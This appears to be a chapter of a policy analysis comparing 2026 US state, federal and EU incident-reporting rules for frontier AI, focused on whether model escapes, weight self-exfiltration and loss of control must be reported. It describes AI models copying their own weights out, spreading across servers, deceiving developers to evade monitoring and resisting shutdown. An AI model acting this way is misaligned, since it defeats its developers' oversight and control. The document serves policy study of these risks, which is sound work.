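Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from companies and institutes that searched their own records and chose to publish the results. Lawmakers have started to require some of these reports. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for the most powerful AI models, including requirements to report incidents, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws by the think tank AEI. Congress is considering several bills, and the European Union has a voluntary code with reporting deadlines.

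None of the laws and policies compared here counts every escape as a catastrophe. They exclude most models, and they differ on whether an escape by a covered model must hurt somebody before the developer has to report it.

### California's injury condition

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Loss of control of a model or the theft of its weights counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

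When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025, it mainly protected whistleblowers and had no rules on incident reporting. Wiener added those rules that summer, and the bill included the injury condition by the time the legislature passed it in September.

For loss of control, California uses a version of the damage rule. One injury, such as a broken arm, is enough to meet it, but property damage doesn't count. A separate clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. So a developer might not have to report an escaped model that destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone.

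The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as loss of control under SB 53. It might count under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls or monitoring. That clause does not require an injury, so it could make a harmless escape reportable because of how the model got out. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

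SB 53's injury condition fits badly with the law's purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to produce more evidence about AI risks on which to base later policies. Escapes that hurt nobody are a good source of such evidence, as OpenAI's early warnings in May and June showed. Ziosi also argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

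Still, some condition for reporting may be necessary because SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. Without one, a cautious company might report even minor incidents, such as an agent opening the wrong folder.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required developers to report several kinds of event within 72 hours, including the escape of a model's weights, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

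Suppose a highly capable model copies its weights to an outside server, and the developer deletes them before anything happens. The developer would probably have had to report this under the first version, because the model could do the same again. A weak model's escape is harder to classify, because the model couldn't cause critical harm but might have escaped through a security flaw that a stronger model could also use.

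Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act, which applies from January 2027, keeps the 72-hour deadline. Its wording on loss of control is similar to California's, so the harmless escape in this example would no longer have to be reported as loss of control.

The first version was better suited to escapes, because the main reason to worry about a harmless escape is that it may make a later disaster more likely. Its weakness was that the developer had to judge the increase in risk, which is much harder to establish than an injury, and would usually prefer to find none.

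### The federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, drops the injury condition. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. They had already published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

The bill's list of critical safety incidents closely resembles California's, but includes any loss of control of a covered model and any theft of its weights. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, and each day of delay can cost it up to $1 million.

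The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does something such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Under this definition, escape is therefore a possible cause of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe is the resulting deaths or damage.

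Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". The term could cover only unsanctioned persistent operation, or it could also cover an agent that spends a few hours outside its sandbox. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports and might define the term through regulations. However, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) calls that officer's rule-making powers "narrow" in a summary, and most of the powers in the July text concern safety frameworks, auditors and the format of reports.

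Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of them had reached the House floor. Trahan published a revised version of the FRONTIER Act in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Unless Congress passes the bill in the next few weeks, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

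The revision changes how the federal bill would treat state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the July text would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan now proposes that the federal law override state laws that protect people less than it does, but not those that protect people more. If the new version keeps July's wording on loss of control, it would probably override California's clause, because that clause leaves out escapes that hurt nobody.

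A second bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would cover failed escape attempts as well as successful ones. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted it, and it reached the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to copy its own weights out without permission. They would also have to report attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems.

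The clause on weights applies only "outside of a testing environment", a limit that could lead to disputes because most of the known incidents of 2026 happened during tests. If a model escaped through a gap in a test environment and then tried to copy its weights, the developer could argue that the model was still being tested, while a regulator could argue that it had left the testing environment.

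Moran's bill also includes near misses, in which a serious incident was likely but something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's conduct, prevented it. UK AISI's test might qualify because a volunteer refused malicious code that an agent was urging the project to accept, but only if accepting the code would have put public safety or national security at serious risk.

### Five days in Europe

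The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its deadlines for a first report depend on what has happened:

- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of a model's weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself.
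- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for other serious harm, such as damage to people's health or to property.

A company that signs the code must report stolen weights sooner than a death. This makes sense if reports are meant to prevent further harm, since the authorities may still find the copy before anyone uses it. An agent that leaves its sandbox without its weights is a less clear case, because its developer would have to decide whether this was some other kind of serious breach.

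These are the main differences between the five texts:

| Text | Models covered | Is a harmless escape reportable? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Not as loss of control | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Very large models, as in California | Not as loss of control | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if it is a loss of control | 72 hours |
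| AI Incident Reporting Act | Models that the Commerce Department designates | Yes, and some attempts are too | 7 days |
| EU code | Usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Yes, if weights leave or the breach is otherwise serious | 5 days |

### Models below the thresholds

The thresholds in the second column of the table exclude most weak models, regardless of what happened. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The student's news summariser falls far below every figure in the table. Lawmakers chose high thresholds partly to spare small companies and researchers the paperwork. The Office of Rep. Obernolte quotes a supporter of the FRONTIER Act who praised it for recognising that not every developer needs the same regulation.

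Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, and its errors are worst for small models that are strong for their size. A common rule of thumb puts a model's training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Suppose a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that copied itself across four countries in Air and colleagues' demonstration, trained on 36 trillion tokens:

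6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a seventeenth of the American threshold and a little over half of the European one. Guan and colleagues also used a small model for their computer worm, since it ran on a single graphics processor. If someone released either model onto the internet and it kept spreading, its developer would probably not have to report this under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, even if it hurt people.

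Developers can build a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a large one. The first version of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but only if the developer had spent more than $5 million on computing to make them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compute counted for a modified model includes the compute used to train the original. A retrained copy of a very large model would therefore still be covered, but a new small model trained only on the large model's outputs apparently would not.

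The gap is likely to grow. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold to cover the models that present a catastrophic risk, taking into account more efficient training methods. More efficient methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary can only raise it, and only Congress could lower it.

Laws can also use capability more directly. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would set "capability or other thresholds", giving particular weight to whether a model can do the things developers must report. A small model that was unusually good at copying itself could therefore qualify if it posed a significant risk to public safety or national security. This approach is closer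 to the capability rule than a compute threshold is, but it requires testing a great many small models.

### Autonomous replication in company policies

Above the compute thresholds, companies have considerable freedom to decide which abilities count as dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. In these frameworks, companies describe the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all began with a threshold for autonomous replication but later removed it or reduced its role.

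Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. A model met this threshold if its average success rate on a set of tasks was 50%, the same fraction that Wijk suggested that year. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the policy would no longer automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic treated this level of autonomy as a step towards more dangerous abilities, especially automating AI research.

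Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a capability level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed that level and added levels for instrumental reasoning, based on whether a model had enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. Phuong and colleagues tested these abilities. The September 2025 version dealt more explicitly with models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

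OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 tracked "model autonomy", a category whose higher levels included surviving and replicating outside the company. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the category with one for AI self-improvement and moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The research topics are abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet all five of these criteria.

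OpenAI also narrowed its definition of autonomous replication. The 2025 description includes the ability to survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and also to commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, without using any of the abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. The agent that builds websites for satisfied customers and spends the profits on copies of itself would meet Wijk's threshold but not OpenAI's.

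These changes bring the companies closer to a rule based on whether a model can cause large-scale harm or defeat human control, rather than whether it can survive. That is a reasonable correction, but the companies made it while models were getting much better at the component tasks of replication. A research topic also commits a company only to keep studying the problem, not to act when a model crosses a threshold. The ability to replicate still affects how long an escape lasts and how far it spreads, whatever the model's other abilities.

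Anthropic's more recent practice of assessing self-exfiltration as one of several pathways to harm seems better than either extreme. The company still has to consider escapes, but it doesn't have to treat every model that can pay for a server as a potential disaster.

### Reports first, emergency orders later

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report every loss of control of a covered model, but the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to suspend or restrict its work on a model only if that work presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anyone who violated such an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

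This division is sensible because it lets Congress define escape broadly without giving officials broad power to stop AI development. LawAI, which studies law and AI, makes a related case for legislation. It says the US government has already been caught by surprise and had to improvise a heavy-handed response, on doubtful legal authority and without due process for the company affected.

The emergency powers cover any risk that is "present or impending", so the second step can be based on expected harm as well as harm already done. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order, lasting no more than 45 days, before finishing a technical assessment. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence.

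The bill requires the risk of catastrophe to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't say how likely the catastrophe has to be. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, a 1% chance that an escaped model was dangerous was enough to justify taking a data centre offline. A developer could argue that a 1% risk is not material, and officials might then hesitate in the cases where acting early would help most.

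The orders also would not cover other companies' servers, where an escaped copy might be running. They restrict a developer's development, deployment and internal use of a model, and they bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If a copy were running on rented servers in three countries, an order could stop the developer from running or improving the original, but it would not require the hosting companies to shut the copy down. Officials would need other laws and help from other governments to do that.

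Several rival proposals have a similar limitation. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers keep the ability to suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. These powers would be valuable against an agent still running on the developer's machines, as OpenAI's was, but much less useful against a copy that had left them. Hashim and colleagues describe two more bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, that would let the government block dangerous models, but blocking a release does not help with a model that has already escaped. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would at least give them a reason to prevent escapes.

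An emergency order is a much stronger measure than a requirement to file a report. The FRONTIER Act adds a step between them by letting the Under Secretary require a new outside assessment after a critical safety incident. But this applies only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that had spent $3 billion could lose control of a very capable model and file its report without facing such an assessment.

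The link between reporting and emergency orders is also weak. The Under Secretary would have to review each developer's report but would have no explicit duty to pass a worrying one to the Secretary, who alone could issue an emergency order. Licensed outside assessors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have such a duty, with a 72-hour limit. Congress could easily give the Under Secretary the same duty.

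All this depends on developers filing honest reports, and they have some reason to conceal escapes. The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this problem better than the FRONTIER Act. It would bar the government from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that filed it, but the government could still act on evidence from elsewhere and fine developers that failed to report. The FRONTIER Act keeps reports confidential but has no comparable protection.

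Both bills miss a chance to learn from escapes by weak models. A large AI company runs many small models alongside its biggest ones, often on the same infrastructure. If a small model got out of a sandbox that the company also used for its most capable model, the company would not have to report it, because under both bills the duty to report depends on which model escaped. Yet the hole in the sandbox would be just as dangerous as if the most capable model had found it, and the company could learn about it with almost no harm done. Congress could fix this by requiring covered developers, but not the student with the forgotten server, to report escapes by any of their models, while keeping the emergency powers for escapes that could cause a catastrophe.
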